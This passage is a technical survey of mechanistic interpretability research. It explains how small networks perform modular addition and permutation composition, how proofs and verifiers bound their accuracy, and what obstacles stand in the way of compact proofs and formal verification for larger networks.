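cos(*ka* + φ) + cos(*kb* + φ) = 2 cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*s* + φ), where *s* = *k*(*a* + *b*)/2.

We can set aside the factor with *a* − *b* for now because it is the same for every neuron in the group. The neuron's output weight for the answer *c* follows the wave cos(*kc* + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. At frequency 12, this rule fits the measured phases with an *R*² above 0.99.

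The phases also cover the whole circle. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were placed at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about equal to their average, so the phases are far from evenly spaced.

A group's score for *c* is therefore the sum over its neurons of

*w* ReLU[cos(*s* + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ),

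where *w* is the combined strength of the neuron's input and output weights.

### From a sum to an integral

With enough neurons, this sum approaches an integral over all phases, up to a constant:

∫ ReLU[cos(*s* + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π.

Yip and colleagues call this replacement the infinite-width lens, because it treats the layer as a finite approximation to one with infinitely many neurons. The integral has an exact solution:

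1. The ReLU gives zero unless *s* + φ lies between −π/2 and π/2, up to full turns. Write *u* for *s* + φ and δ for *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*). Since 2*s* = *k*(*a* + *b*), the angle *kc* + 2φ equals 2*u* − δ, and the integral becomes ∫ cos(*u*) cos(2*u* − δ) d*u*, from −π/2 to π/2.
2. Expand cos(2*u* − δ) into cos(2*u*) cos(δ) + sin(2*u*) sin(δ). The sine part contributes nothing, because cos(*u*) sin(2*u*) takes opposite values at *u* and −*u*.
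3. This leaves cos(δ) times the integral of cos(*u*) cos(2*u*), which equals ½[cos(*u*) + cos(3*u*)]. Over this range, cos(*u*) integrates to 2 and cos(3*u*) to −2/3, so the result is ½ × (2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

The integral is therefore

(2/3) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the clock's score apart from the constant. Restoring the factor with *a* − *b* gives the pizza's score.

The absolute value in the pizza's score comes from the doubled phase. When the factor with *a* − *b* is negative, every neuron in the group receives −cos(*s* + φ) instead of cos(*s* + φ). Shifting all the phases by half a circle reverses this sign but shifts 2φ by a full circle, so the integral is the same in both cases.

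### Neurons as rectangles

The area under a curve can be estimated by covering it with thin rectangles and adding up their areas. In this network, each neuron acts as one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width is the neuron's weight *w*, rescaled so that the widths in a group add up to a full circle. Changing the input or answer changes the curve but not the widths or phases.

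The estimate improves quickly as the number of neurons grows. For the right answer, the integral is 0.667. With evenly spaced neurons, one of them at the peak of the curve, the estimate is 0.785 for 8 neurons, 0.693 for 16 and 0.673 for 32. The real group for frequency 12 has more than 100 neurons, but they are unevenly spaced, so more of them are needed for the same accuracy.

### Bounding the error

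To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two halves:

ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2.

At a neuron's main frequency, the *x*/2 half integrates to zero. Because this half is also linear, its effect can be stored as one set of scores for *a* plus another for *b*, without running every pair. The rest of the argument concerns the absolute-value half and uses the curve |cos(*s* + φ)| cos(*kc* + 2φ), whose integral is (4/3) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

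The slope of this curve never exceeds 2, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are. At a distance *d* from a neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2*d*. If the phase lies inside the rectangle, at distances *x* and *y* from its two edges, the rectangle's area differs from the area under the curve by at most *x*² + *y*². For a rectangle 0.06 wide with the phase at its centre, this bound is 0.0018.

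The rectangles have to fit end to end around the circle, so small mismatches between widths and phases accumulate and can also leave a phase outside its rectangle. The limit is then *y*² − *x*², where *x* and *y* are the distances from the phase to the nearer and farther edges. For the same rectangle, a phase 0.05 beyond the nearer edge raises the limit to 0.0096. Yip and colleagues swap the formulas for these two cases in their paper. If their program has the same mistake, their bounds need to be recomputed.

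The full bound sums these limits over all the neurons in a group and adds an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. None of this depends on *a*, *b* or *c*, so a program needs to go through the neurons only once. It then goes through the 59 possible sums once to find the typical size of the integral. Computing the bound therefore takes about 512 + 59 = 571 steps, while measuring the actual error takes 512 × 59, or about 30,000. With ten times as many neurons and a modulus ten times as large, the bound would take about 5,700 steps and the measurement about 3 million.

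This count assumes that someone has already extracted the phases and widths from the weights. Confirming that the weights follow these waves still takes time proportional to the number of neurons times the modulus. Yip and colleagues expect a faster check to be relatively straightforward, but they left it for future work.

Because the curve repeats every half circle, the program can tighten the bound further by laying one half of the circle over the other and using rectangles half as wide. At frequency 12, this lowers the bound from 0.73 to 0.59. The table gives the results as a fraction of the integral's average size, 0.85, so estimating every integral as zero would give a relative error of 1.

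| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are informative, but they are 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors, because the slope argument allows for every rectangle erring in the same direction. In the network, extra width in one place partly cancels missing width next to it. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this cancellation efficiently.

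Splitting the ReLU also matters. The same method applied to the whole ReLU gives an absolute error bound of 0.55 for frequency 12, which is worse than the average error of 0.42 from estimating every integral as zero. The bounds for the other frequencies are between 0.34 and 0.40, only slightly better than 0.42.

### The other networks

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, and in another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons failed to match. Of the 100 matching networks, 78 followed the doubled-phase rule closely at all their frequencies. The team counted phases as evenly spread if the standard deviation of the gaps between them was below the average gap. Only 54 of the 100 networks passed this test, about as many as would pass with randomly placed phases.

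The 100 networks use 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of these, all the measured errors were below 0.1, and the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the estimate of zero. The 0.40 is an absolute bound, equivalent to a relative error of 0.47, which is close to the better results in the table.

These figures cover only networks that passed two filters. If the 51 excluded networks use about as many frequencies each as the included ones, the 295 successes are a little over half of all frequencies. The integration account seems to describe a common solution, but the study doesn't establish it for every network trained on this task.

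### No accuracy guarantee yet

The bound limits how far one idealised part of the layer can differ from an integral, but it doesn't establish how many of the 3,481 inputs the network answers correctly. A bound on the final scores would also have to cover the linear half of the ReLU, the weaker frequencies in each neuron, the layer's biases and the connection that carries information past the MLP. The team's measurements suggest that some of these effects are small, but measuring them on this network's inputs is the brute-force check that the proof is meant to replace.

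Even without the omitted terms, the bounds would probably be too loose to prove that the right answer scores highest. Suppose the four frequencies count equally and *a* = *b*, which is the best case for the pizza. The right answer then leads the best wrong one by about 2.8. The four absolute error bounds add up to about 1.9 for each answer, and the errors could lower the right answer's score while raising the wrong one's, so a proof would have to allow for a loss of 3.7. The actual errors add up to only about 0.2 for each answer, far too little to change the result.

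The work therefore falls well short of the Max-of-K proofs, whose programs return a valid accuracy bound for any weights. It contributes a compact account of a nonlinear step that researchers could previously check only by running it.

### Why a pizza network has clock scores

Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the network's scores. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation (*R*² = 0.98) and the pizza formula explained 86%, even though the network has constant attention and so should follow the pizza formula. When they fitted only the part of the scores that comes from the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

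*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial scores that follow the pizza formula perfectly, and vice versa. A figure of 85% or 86% is therefore only slightly above what the wrong formula would get. The 98% and 99% figures are more informative, and suggest that the linear half of the ReLU turns pizza scores into something close to clock scores.

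It does so through a weaker wave in each neuron, which the account above leaves out. The secondary frequency is almost always double the main one. Neurons with a main frequency of 12 have a secondary frequency of 24, and those with 22 have 44, which is equivalent to 15 because 59 − 44 = 15. The secondary wave's phase is about 2φ + π. Integrating its contribution in the same way gives, in proportion to its strength,

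−(π/2) cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

When *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer's score where the pizza formula contributes least. When *a* = *b*, it lowers the score, but the pizza formula contributes most there. In the pizza formula, the factor in front of cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) ranges from 0 to 1. If the secondary term is a third as strong, the combined factor ranges only from 0.33 to 0.71, which is much closer to the constant factor in the clock formula.

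This derivation passes the secondary wave through the ReLU separately, although a real neuron adds its waves together first. This approximation affects only the absolute-value half of the ReLU. The term here comes entirely from the linear half, where adding the waves before or after this step gives the same result.

The pattern also appeared in the other networks, where about 84% of the neurons had a secondary frequency double their main one. So a network can have clock-like scores even though its MLP layer carries out the pizza algorithm.

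### Later work on modular addition

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled and widely spread phases in networks without attention, using a modulus of 23 and 512 neurons. They also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |*x*| or *x*², but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with *x* or *x*³. This supports the view that the network performs the addition mainly through the absolute-value half of the ReLU.

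He et al. also derived an exact formula for the final scores when neurons square their inputs. The scores peak at the right answer, with two false peaks half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*. With squaring, the sum over neurons can equal the integral exactly with as few as three evenly spaced phases. The ReLU's sharp corner makes its estimate inexact. The formula assumes that every frequency is present and that the phases balance perfectly, so it explains an idealised network and doesn't bound the error of a trained one.

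Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 97, with separate input weights for *a* and *b*. The input weights followed near-square waves, which switch abruptly between a high and a low value, instead of cosines. The output phase was the sum of the two input phases, which becomes Yip and colleagues' doubling rule when the two input phases are equal. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same sum rule for a generalised form of modular addition.

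Swaroop also built networks from scratch with cosine weights and random phases. They were right 75% of the time with 128 neurons, 98% with 256, and 99.99% with 512. He proved that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of neurons goes to infinity, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a similar proof. These results support the infinite-width approach, but they concern constructed networks, so a particular trained network still needs its own error bound.

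Two studies by overlapping teams cast doubt on whether the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. In one, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to four layers on many different moduli. They argue that both algorithms are versions of one more general algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the frequencies together identify it. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also found that secondary frequencies became less common in wider layers, so the correction in Yip and colleagues' networks may be partly due to the networks' size.

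Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the clock doesn't arise naturally. They examined hundreds of networks with a modulus of 59, along with a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both published networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the filled disc that comes from averaging two points on a circle, not the ring that the clock requires. Yip and colleagues' finding makes this conclusion easier to believe, because clock-like scores had been part of the evidence for the clock. The evidence still comes from one task and a few architectures, and the claim doesn't extend to networks that keep the two inputs separate, which form a torus instead.

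### What the infinite-width approach needs

Yip and colleagues give three conditions for using the approach on another layer. The neurons must have an order along a single variable, as they do here by phase. Each neuron's weight must roughly match the gap between its neighbours, so it can serve as a rectangle's width. The output must also change little from one neuron to the next, for every input. If a researcher can solve the resulting integral, the curve's slope and the rectangle widths bound the error for all inputs at once.

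In modular addition, the right variable could be found from the weights, because Fourier analysis gives every neuron a frequency and a phase. Even Swaroop's square waves would require a new integral. Yip and colleagues describe the work as highly labour-intensive and think it will need automated tools to be of practical use. They consider it most promising for other problems that rely heavily on Fourier analysis, such as signal processing.

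## Comparing rival explanations by proof: networks that learn group operations

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group operation. In 2023, two teams reverse-engineered small networks trained on another group operation, rearranging five objects, and reached different conclusions about how the networks worked. Each explanation passed its own team's tests. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third explanation and used proofs to compare it with one of the earlier two.

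### Rearranging five objects

A permutation of five objects is a rule for rearranging them, such as "swap the objects in places 1 and 2". There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place. Doing one permutation after another always gives a permutation, and every permutation has another that undoes it, or undoes itself. A finite group is a finite set of operations with these properties. The order of permutations can matter, unlike the order of numbers in modular addition. If we swap places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3, the object from place 1 ends up in place 3. In the opposite order, it ends up in place 2.

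The network receives two permutations, *x* and *y*, and has to output their product *xy*, which means doing *y* first and then *x*. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. The network has no attention, only one hidden layer, here of 128 ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a number for *x* to a number for *y*, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each candidate answer *z*:

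score(*z*) = bias(*z*) + the sum over neurons of *u*(*z*) ReLU[*l*(*x*) + *r*(*y*)].

Each neuron therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, *l*, *r* and *u*. An explanation has to identify the pattern in these lists and show how the neurons together produce the right answer.

### The matrix account

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The simplest useful representation for permutations is the sign, which is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

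In this account, the network looks up the matrices for *x* and *y* and uses its ReLUs to multiply them. It then scores each candidate *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for undoing *z* and then doing *xy*. If *z* is right, the combined permutation leaves every object in place, which gives the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects left in place minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the same procedure gives the clock's cosine scores.

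The evidence for this was strong. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Using only these traces as the scores lowered the network's loss by 70%. The input weights varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. The researchers also recovered the standard matrices for *xy* almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Removing the part of the activations that encoded these matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 from treating all 120 answers as equally likely. They found the same signs of matrix multiplication in transformers and in networks trained on six other groups.

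The explanation had a gap at the multiplication step, because Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLUs could multiply 1 × 1 matrices but not how they could multiply larger ones. In the neurons that used the standard representation, the matrix for *xy* accounted for only 11% of the variation, while the separate matrices for *x* and *y* accounted for 77%.

### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the sign. Most of the neurons' input lists contained only a few distinct values. For example, one neuron's number for *y* might depend only on where *y* moves the object in place 5. This divides the 120 permutations into five sets of 24. The 24 permutations that leave that object in place form a subgroup, a smaller group within the group,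 and the five sets are its cosets.

The table shows how such a neuron works, using an example from Stander and colleagues.

| Place | Number for *x*, if it moves the object in this place to place 1 | Number for *y*, if it moves the object in place 5 to this place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If *y* moves an object from place 5 to place 2 and *x* then moves it from place 2 to place 1, the two numbers cancel. They cancel only when *xy* moves the object from place 5 to place 1. Otherwise their sum is positive or negative, and the ReLU turns a negative sum into zero. An active neuron therefore rules out every answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place, the network can identify *xy*.

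Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. Over 99% of the neurons passed their test for cosets, and the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total in the vast majority of these. Removing the neurons that failed the test did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Output weights also followed the cosets, with an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons tied to the same coset and about zero between neurons tied only to related subgroups.

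This account also explains why the output scores looked like traces. A network that rules out answers in this way gives an answer a higher score when the answer and *xy* send more of the objects to the same places. In the standard representation, the number of these objects is exactly the trace plus 1, so trace-like scores can't show which method the network uses.

### Vectors that the group permutes

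Wu and colleagues found that the explanation lacked an account of how the neurons fit together. In their account, each neuron encodes two members of a small set of vectors that the group's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. A permutation that moves an object from place 5 to place 1 turns the fifth vector into the first.

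Call these vectors *b*₁ to *b*₅, and write ρ(*x*) for the matrix that represents *x*. There is a neuron for every ordered pair (*bⱼ*, *bₖ*), 25 in all, and the neurons share one further vector *a*. Apart from scaling, a neuron's three lists are

*l*(*x*) = *bⱼ* · ρ(*x*)*a*, *r*(*y*) = −*a* · ρ(*y*)*bₖ*, and *u*(*z*) = −*bⱼ* · ρ(*z*)*bₖ*.

These formulas are simpler for the five vectors. The dot products of *a* with *b*₁ to *b*₅ are five numbers, *v*₁ to *v*₅. If *x* moves an object from place *p* to place *j*, and *y* moves one from place *k* to place *q*, the neuron's input is *v_p* − *v_q*. For the neuron in the table above, *j* = 1, *k* = 5 and the five numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its output weight is −0.8 for answers that move an object from place 5 to place 1, and 0.2 for all others.

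Since all 25 neurons use the same five numbers, we can add up their effects. The total is

score(*z*) = *C* − the sum over places *m* of ReLU[*v*_*w*(*m*) − *v_m*],

where *C* is a constant and *w* is the permutation that undoes *y*, does *z*, and then undoes *x*. If *z* is the right answer, *w* leaves everything in place, so nothing is subtracted. With the numbers above, *C* is 8, so the right answer scores 8. An answer for which *w* swaps places 1 and 2 scores 6, and one for which it swaps places 1 and 5 scores 0. As long as the five numbers are all different, every wrong answer scores below 8.

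The inputs affect the score only through *w*, which describes how the candidate answer relates to the true one. Changing *x* and *y* changes which answer gets which score, but not the 120 scores themselves. The right answer therefore has the same lead, 2 in this example, on all 14,400 inputs. If the network follows the formulas exactly, one forward pass on any input is enough to find this lead.

Both earlier teams had described single neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that an input list has the new form if and only if it combines entries from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and is constant on cosets. Neither property alone is enough, and neither implies that the neurons share one vector *a* or cover every pair.

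The new account also helps explain why networks in the earlier results learned some representations more often than others. The standard representation and its product with the sign both use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest set of vectors has 5 members and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 and needs 100. Networks never learned the six-dimensional representation, which would need 400 neurons. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by set size, smallest first, gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. The match is less clear in the middle, where Chughtai and colleagues described three representations as about equally common.

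### From an explanation to a verifier

To turn this account into a proof, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier that takes a network's weights and a label for each neuron. The label names the neuron's representation, its vectors and its strength. The verifier then works in five steps:

1. It checks that the group permutes each set of vectors, that the neurons using a set share the same *a*, and that every pair has equal total strength. The sign, which needs only a few neurons and a bias, has its own check.
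2. It builds an idealised model whose weights follow the formulas exactly.
3. It runs this model once to find its margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one.
4. For each input, it bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised model's. It adds the most that any wrong answer could gain to the amount that the right answer loses.
5. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this sum. Their share of the 14,400 inputs is the accuracy bound. As in the Max-of-K proofs, every other input counts as wrong, even if the network answers it correctly.

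Comparing every score in step 4 would take as long as brute force, so the verifier instead uses the rule that the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. It computes the hidden activations for each input, but finds the largest difference between the two models' output weights only once and reuses it. Because it doesn't compute a score for every candidate answer, its main computation takes time proportional to 128 × 120² (1.8 million), compared with 128 × 120³ (221 million) for brute force.

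As before, a false explanation can't raise the bound above the true accuracy. If someone submitted labels for a perfect network unrelated to the real one, its margin might be large. But step 4 uses the real weights, so the distance between the two models would also be large, and few inputs, if any, would count. This protection let Wu and colleagues run their automatic labelling several times on each network and keep the labels that gave the highest bound. The labelling step that groups similar vectors was unreliable, but its mistakes could only weaken the bound.

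Wu and colleagues wrote a second verifier for the coset account, which averages each neuron's input weights within cosets and assumes the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. For example, the account allows the neuron in the table to use 4, 0.01, 0, −2 and −4. Its inputs would cancel in the same cases, but it would hardly react when the object's path missed by one place, between 2 and 3. The account also requires lower output weights for the excluded answers but doesn't specify how much lower, and it doesn't include the bias, which is large in the trained networks. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested this verifier on networks trained without a bias.

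### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on 40% of the input pairs and computed bounds over all 14,400.

| Method | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Permuted vectors, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Permuted vectors, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | – |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half of all the networks. The 55 networks that fit the explanation contributed almost the entire average. In 0.75 seconds, brute force could check about a third of the inputs and prove an accuracy of 34%, so the explanation gives a much better bound than brute force on the networks it fits and a worse one on most of the others. The time saved is modest because the groups are small and the step counts leave out constant factors, but it should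 grow with larger groups.

The other 45 networks depart from the account in one or both of two ways. In some, the vector *a* differs between neurons. The right answer can still score highest, but its lead depends on the input, so a single forward pass no longer covers the other inputs. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests training found a poorer solution. In some, neurons for some pairs of vectors are missing. Wu and colleagues suspect these networks approximate the full sum the way the modular-addition networks approximate an integral, but they haven't shown this.

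They found these two departures by inspecting networks with poor bounds, so they chose the group behind the 91.7% figure partly by looking at the results. However, the departures are visible in the weights, and the verifier checks for them directly. All 100 networks had both single-neuron properties that the earlier teams reported, so checking for those properties alone couldn't have revealed the problem.

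The account fits some groups less well. The team also obtained informative bounds for the permutations of four objects and the 60 even permutations of five, but 48% of the networks trained on the first group and 78% of those trained on the second did not fit the account. Groups that need large sets of vectors relative to their size were more likely to have missing pairs. The same approach gave no useful bound on the networks' loss, which depends on their confidence as well as on which answer scores highest.

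The table has no row for the matrix account because Wu and colleagues didn't build a separate verifier for it. That account doesn't explain how the ReLU step works, so they had no shortcut for checking how a network gets from the matrices for *x* and *y* to the matrix for *xy*.

### The same interventions without cosets

Stander and colleagues had also supported the coset account with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so a network has no useful cosets to learn. The table gives the mean accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

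| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left inputs only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

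Every change had the same kind of effect in both. Stander and colleagues had given particular weight to the absolute-value result because the network's loss fell, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect. But the linear half of the ReLU cancels out in the permuted-vector circuit, as it largely does in modular addition. Using the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the part that remains, whether or not the network uses cosets.

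The two kinds of network may have more in common than this comparison assumes. McCracken and colleagues describe modular-addition networks using "approximate cosets", sets of inputs that a neuron responds to in almost the same way. If they are right, the interventions may have detected a mechanism that both kinds of network share, in which the left and right inputs cancel for the correct answer. The interventions still can't show that the sets are true cosets. Stander and colleagues' other evidence, that most neurons are almost perfectly constant on cosets, is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the interventions.

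### How much a bound of zero shows

Wu and colleagues warn against treating the coset verifier's 0% as a refutation. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound may mean that the explanation is incomplete, or only that the proof translates it badly. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been harsher than necessary. The team also wrote both verifiers and had more reason to refine the one for its own account.

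A set of extra conditions provides better evidence that the coset account is incomplete. A network that satisfied both the coset pattern and these conditions would answer every input correctly. The trained networks don't match the conditions closely, so something outside the coset account must explain their accuracy. The permuted-vector account supplies much of the missing explanation for about half the networks, and it implies the coset pattern. The difference between 0% and 50.4% therefore reflects how much each account specifies about the network, rather than one being true and the other false.

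Interventions, like causal scrubbing, have the opposite weakness. The coset account predicted their results correctly, but this gave it little support because other mechanisms predicted the same results.

### Later work on these networks

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives a theoretical reason for the single-neuron patterns that Wu and colleagues observed in trained networks. It proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single representation. It also proves that the matrices describing the neuron's three lists become rank one, with the output matrix proportional to the product of the two input matrices. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLU, and that training covers every input pair. It describes how the neurons work together only for groups in which order doesn't matter, so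 it doesn't explain why many permutation networks share one vector *a* and cover all the pairs.

Not all researchers have adopted the new account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two earlier ones and calls its own rank-one construction essentially equivalent to theirs. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still extends the matrix account.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites the group-operation proofs as evidence that more detailed explanations give better bounds. It also identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand, as the main bottleneck for larger models. Wu and colleagues automated the labelling of neurons but had to design the verifier themselves for one task and networks with a single hidden layer.

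## Obstacles to proofs about larger networks

The group-operation verifier needs only one forward pass to find its idealised model's margin. Nearly all its remaining time goes into bounding how far the real network departs from that model. Gross told Filan that essentially all the work in the Max-of-K proofs also goes into error terms. These terms grow quickly in larger networks and cause most of the obstacles to compact proofs.

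### Structureless noise

In the Max-of-K networks, the query-key matrix for tokens is a product of four smaller matrices: the query weights, the key weights and an embedding matrix on each side. A single rank-one piece of this product encodes the attention rule. If a researcher subtracts the directions that make up this piece from all four factors, the remaining numbers look roughly random and seem to do nothing useful. Gross thinks the networks would perform slightly better without them. Gross and colleagues call the resulting errors structureless because no known pattern in the numbers helps bound their effect.

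A proof still has to show that these leftovers are harmless. The exact limit on differences within a row of this product is about 1.8, while the methods that take less compute give 5.7 and 97. A limit of 97 is far larger than the gap in the attention rule, where a number's score exceeds its neighbour's by only 1.24, or about 7 before the network's usual scaling.

The easily computed bounds are so loose because random numbers mostly cancel when added, while a worst-case bound must cover the case where they don't. The sum of 100 numbers that are each +1 or −1 at random is typically about 10 away from zero, but it can be as far away as 100. If 100 such sums are added with random signs, and 100 of those results are added the same way, the total is typically about 1,000 away from zero, and the worst case is a million. Over these three steps, the ratio of the worst case to the typical result grows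 from 10 to 1,000.

The accuracy bound from the low-rank query-key proof falls from 0.675 to 0.284 if the program uses only the singular values of the matrices left over from the low-rank approximation.

Filan suggested checking a random sample of the product's entries. Each entry takes little work to compute, because a program can pass a single row through the factors in turn. But if 1% of the entries were large, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time, so this method can give only a probabilistic bound. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it. He noted that several paths through a network can share a matrix, so a researcher would have to decide whether those paths should share samples.

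The problem is harder in larger networks because a signal that is noise to one circuit can be useful to another, which rules out simply deleting it. Such a signal usually does little harm, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Confirming that 10,000 directions are nearly perpendicular to each other takes about 50 million comparisons, one for each pair. Gross said that a much faster check for arbitrary directions would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

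He compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A proof must describe the growth processes and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the structure that produces a behaviour, and much less on showing that nothing else in the network interferes with it.

### Nonlinear layers and depth

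Filan asked why a proof can't just multiply the matrices out. Gross agreed that this would be feasible even in a large network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, since it takes far less computation than running the network on every text. But this works only if there is no nonlinear operation between the matrices.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is 0.1 according to the explanation, but the noise can change it by up to 0.3. The neuron may be on or off, so the proof has to cover both cases. With 10 such neurons in a layer, there are up to 1,024 patterns, and with three such layers there are up to about a billion. The program can avoid listing them by keeping only an upper and lower limit for each neuron. However, these limits don't record which values occur together, and they get wider with every layer.

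Either the length of the proof or the looseness of its bound can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list this growth as an open problem for compact proofs and suggest studying it in induction heads, which need only two attention layers.

### What standard verifiers certify

Programs that verify neural networks carry a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network (interval propagation) and divide the inputs into smaller groups when those limits are too wide (case splitting).

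For example, take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output is their sum. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation puts the output between 0 and 2. The output never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never on together. If the program treats positive and negative *x* as separate cases, one neuron is always zero in each case, and the upper bound falls to 1.

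For networks made of ReLUs and linear steps, a program can in principle get an exact answer by splitting the problem into enough cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as networks grow. Practical verifiers therefore use looser bounds and stop at a time limit.

Researchers mostly use these programs to certify behaviour near one input, such as on all versions of an image in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This keeps the problem manageable because a small change can't switch most neurons on or off. Over the whole range of inputs, nearly every neuron may be on for some inputs and off for others, so the program has many more cases to check.

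### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a standard verifier to find circuits in image networks. The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. After each removal, the verifier checks whether the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's. To make this an ordinary verification problem, they joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and had the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs.

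They certified two properties. Input robustness means the circuit agrees with the network on every image close to the chosen ones when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. Patching robustness means the circuit agrees with the network on the chosen images themselves when the rest of the network is set to any values it could take on nearby images. This covers a continuous range of replacement values, whereas ordinary ablation tests only a few.

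The table gives average results for circuits that each cover three images. The parts are neurons for the handwritten digits; for the other tasks they are convolutional filters, which scan an image for a local pattern. The third column shows how often circuits chosen by testing only the images themselves were also robust to nearby inputs.

| Task | Parts in the network | Uncertified circuits that were robust | Input-robust circuit: parts, time | Patching-robust circuit: parts, time |
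|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 19.2, 50 min | 65.6, 90 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 27.6% | 29.6, 17 min | 34.3, 48 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 15.8, 10 min | 17.0, 12 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 6.8, 3 min | 5.4, 3 min |

The uncertified searches took less than a second and produced circuits of similar size, but most of those circuits were fragile in a way that ordinary testing didn't reveal. The networks are small. The digit network has 10,479 trainable parameters, and the others have a few hundred thousand at most, judging by their layer sizes.

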